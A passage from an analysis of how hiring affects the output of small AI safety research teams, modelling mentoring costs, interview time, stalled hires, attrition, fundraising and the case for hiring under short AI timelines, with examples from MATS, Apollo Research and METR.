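If the team in the middle case instead takes on three people on the same day, each needs half of an incumbent's time. That takes up 1.5 of the team's six people, so output immediately drops by 25 percent. Output returns to its old level at month 4, when the new hires produce as much as the team loses by training them, and the team has made up the lost work by month 8. The loss per hire is the same as when they arrive one by one, but most of it falls in the first few weeks, which matters if the team has a report due that quarter.

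### Costs the calculation leaves out

The most serious omission is probably the value of senior researchers' time. MATS calls research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and scope projects without constant guidance, perhaps the most essential skill in the field and the hardest to cultivate. If an hour from any of the original six is worth three hours from a ramped-up newcomer (v = 3), output in the middle case bottoms out 15 percent below its old level at about month 7, instead of 8 percent below at month 4, and doesn't recover fully until month 15.

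The problem is worse if only two of the six have this judgment and they do all the mentoring. By month 12 they would spend three-quarters of their time on newcomers. If their hours are worth three times everybody else's, the value of the team's work falls by at most 27 percent.

Some of that work doesn't need a top researcher. 80,000 Hours points out that people who have worked as project managers or executive coaches can make excellent research managers. In a team of six, though, a full-time manager would be a large expense. Yams, Jones and colleagues found that organizations with fewer than ten staff often saw little need for one and that the need became strong at around 20. A team growing from six to 12 is still below 20, so its researchers will probably have to do the managing themselves.

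Interviewing takes time from the same people. In a discussion with donors on Manifund, a funding website, Apollo Research said most hiring rounds take three months from the job advertisement to onboarding. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's diary, records 31 hours spent on one application, with nine interviews in a single week, although most applicants had fewer. Each interview also takes at least one interviewer's time.

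Suppose the team spends 80 hours on screening and interviews for each hire, though this figure is only a guess. Hiring one person every two months would then take a quarter of one person's time. That adds about four percentage points to every dip in the table, and the loss begins about three months before the first new hire arrives.

Some hiring managers suggested four-week work trials to MATS as a better way to choose people. A trial means briefly onboarding someone who may never join. If each candidate needs half of an incumbent's time for a month, trying two people for every job takes one person-month of staff time per hire, compared with three for mentoring the person who gets the job. The trials may still be worthwhile, because a poor choice sets the team back more than a trial does.

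Suppose a newcomer in the middle case stalls after three months at a quarter of full productivity and keeps needing the same amount of help. This reduces the team's total output by about 1.3 person-months if they leave after six months and 2.1 if they stay for a year. A newcomer who ramps up as planned adds 3 person-months over the year. If one hire in three stalls this way and stays for the year, the average gain per hire falls to 1.3 person-months.

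A good hire can also become a net loss by leaving early. In the slow case, a researcher who leaves after a one-year contract has reduced the team's total output by 1.5 person-months. Losing an incumbent is worse. If one of the original six leaves at month 4 of the middle case, output falls to a quarter below its starting level and doesn't recover until about month 11, even if the other five take over all the mentoring. Non-profits face this risk. In its one-year update, Apollo wrote that limited funding had made it harder to hire and keep people, some of whom took jobs in industry.

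A bigger team also has to raise more money. In its early funding appeal, Apollo budgeted $200,000 a year per person. At that rate, doubling a team of six adds $1.2 million a year. More than a year later, in the 18-month update, Apollo's leaders still reported that fundraising had "meaningfully detracted" from their time for technical work and management. In a small team, those leaders are likely to mentor new hires too.

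The team may not notice any of these losses, because research output is hard to count. If each of the original six members would normally finish two papers a year, the team would expect to finish eight papers by month 8, give or take about three by chance. In the middle case, it is 2.7 person-months behind by then, which is less than half a paper. In the slow case, the shortfall by month 16 is under two papers out of 16, with a chance variation of about four.

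Measuring output by something more frequent than papers is also becoming harder. METR measures what AI systems can do, and its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes how its trials of how much AI speeds up developers became unreliable. This was partly because many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the hours they spend on a task are no longer a good measure of how much work they have done.

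### Reasons to grow anyway

For some teams, the result of hiring is easily worth a dip in output. If the team in the middle case stops hiring at 12 people, it will produce twice as much as the original six once everyone has ramped up, assuming there is enough useful work and coordination doesn't take up much of the gain. Waiting for a quiet period to hire only delays that gain.

Apollo gave six reasons for growing quickly in its discussion with donors. It had more experiments than people to run them, the team already worked well together, several members had supervised others, good candidates were easy to onboard, AI development would continue in the meantime, and Apollo could always pause hiring. Apollo agreed that warnings against growing too fast were good advice in general.

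Its first reason matters most, because the model depends on newcomers having something useful to do. Apollo said it wouldn't try to grow if it were short of ideas. A team that can't yet say what kind of research it wants to produce has little to teach newcomers and no good way to judge their progress. Apollo had plenty of ideas, but it later judged that it had scoped some early projects too broadly and tried to scale one up too soon.

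The option to stop hiring is valuable, but output still takes months to recover, and stopping can't undo a poor hire. If the team in the middle case stops hiring at month 4, its output returns to the old level at month 6 instead of month 8. If another person has already accepted an offer and arrives at month 5, recovery takes until month 7.

A team can grow much faster without losing output when new hires bring a method it lacks, because they can help colleagues early on. Hiring people who already know the organization can have the same effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June mentions that METR gave full-time jobs to some of its strongest infrastructure contractors, who presumably needed little introduction to its systems.

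A team that cares about the whole field may also count the benefit to other organizations. MATS reports that about 80 percent of its 446 alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10 percent have co-founded start-ups, including Apollo Research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the average for all such fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80 percent, and that there are reasons it could be lower. Some alumni would have entered the field without any program, so the 80 percent doesn't measure what the training achieved.

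MATS exists to train people who will work elsewhere, but a small research team does this only as a side effect. Some of what people learn is specific to one workplace, so they won't arrive at their next employer fully productive. In the middle case, the team is still at least three person-months ahead when someone leaves after a year. In the slow case, the team has in effect given up some of its own output to train another organization's recruit. Its funders may be happy with that, but the team should ask them before it promises the same number of papers.

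Peers can also take over some of the teaching as a group grows. In the winter 2023–24 program, 38 percent of fellows told MATS that mentorship was the most valuable element, so most put something else first. This suggests that newcomers need more than a senior researcher's time, though it doesn't show how much fellows learned from each other.

### Hiring when the time may be short

Many people in AI safety expect AI systems to take over much of their research within a few years. For a team with this view, a year-long ramp-up is often a reason to hire now or not at all, rather than a reason to reject the candidate outright.

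Suppose a team cares only about work finished in the next two years, and recruiting takes three months. A hire it starts recruiting now has 21 months to contribute, while one it starts recruiting in a year has nine. The table shows what each adds over the two years, in person-months of a ramped-up newcomer's work.

| Kind of hire | Start recruiting now | Start in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 17.3 | 5.3 |
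| Middle | 12.0 | 0.6 |
| Middle, with seniors' time worth three times as much | 6.0 | −5.1 |
| Slow | 3.3 | −2.0 |

Delaying hiring by a year removes almost the entire gain in the middle case and turns the slow case into a loss. Short timelines therefore strengthen the argument for hiring soon, as long as new hires learn reasonably fast, and weaken the argument for growing steadily until the end.

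Automation complicates this by changing the value of a newcomer's work. In MATS's second set of interviews, organizations said they expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste and strategic judgment. METR's mid-2026 assessment fits that expectation. AI agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment.

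A newcomer hired mainly to run experiments could still be worth the mentoring. If AI takes over all of that person's tasks after 18 months, the hire in the middle case has added nine person-months by then, or three if seniors' time is worth three times as much as the newcomer's. But these figures compare hiring with doing nothing, and the seniors could instead spend the same hours directing AI agents. If the agents can already do most of a newcomer's first-year work, the hire has to add more than the seniors would by directing them. METR's recent data suggest that newer AI models speed developers up materially, although METR can't tell by how much.

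Supervising agents also takes senior engineers' time. MATS's interviewees reported that junior engineers often accept badly designed AI code, which others later have to rewrite, while experienced engineers notice the problems and correct them. So the people best able to supervise agents are also those who would mentor newcomers, and both tasks increase the demand for their time. That raises v and makes a slow hire harder to justify.

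There is still a case for hiring junior people. Experienced people are scarce, and a junior who joins now and ramps up in a year could start supervising agents and other newcomers well within the two to five years the interviewees had in mind. The case is strongest for juniors who show good judgment early and weakest for those whose main strength is writing code quickly.

### Signs that a team is growing too fast

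A team can see how much time mentoring takes from senior staff's own work by tracking their hours, long before the effect appears in the number of papers. Each of the original six can record once a week roughly how many hours they spent on newcomers. In the middle case, their time for other work falls from 40 hours a week to about 34 at month 4, 31 at month 8 and 30 at month 12. If it has already fallen to 30 at month 4, the true m0 is about 0.9, and the team should delay its next hire.

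At month 4, this total is about six hours a week from each senior in both the middle and slow cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart at first. The difference shows up sooner in how much help the first newcomer needs. After seven months on the team, that person should need about eight hours of help a week in the middle case and 14 in the slow one. A team near 14 hours can expect its output to stay below the old level for more than a year if it keeps hiring at the same pace.

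A team can tell from its review queue whether newcomers are getting help in time. The most useful figure is how long the oldest draft or experiment plan has waited for a senior's comments. If that wait grows month after month, work is arriving faster than seniors can read it. Reviewers under pressure can also keep the queue short by approving work without comment, as they increasingly did at the software company that He and colleagues studied, so the team should also check how many reviews of newcomers' work contain written comments.

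The number of newcomers per mentor is the easiest sign to check before making an offer. With m0 = 0.5 and mentors who can spare a quarter of their time, the limit is one newcomer per mentor when arrivals are spread out, and one for every two mentors when people start on the same day. Only people who actually mentor count. If just three of the original six do, the team in the middle case has two newcomers per mentor by the end of the year, and each mentor spends half the week teaching. If a hiring round takes three months, the team has to decide in month 6, before it advertises the job, whether someone should join in month 9, based on how many newcomers each mentor will have by then.
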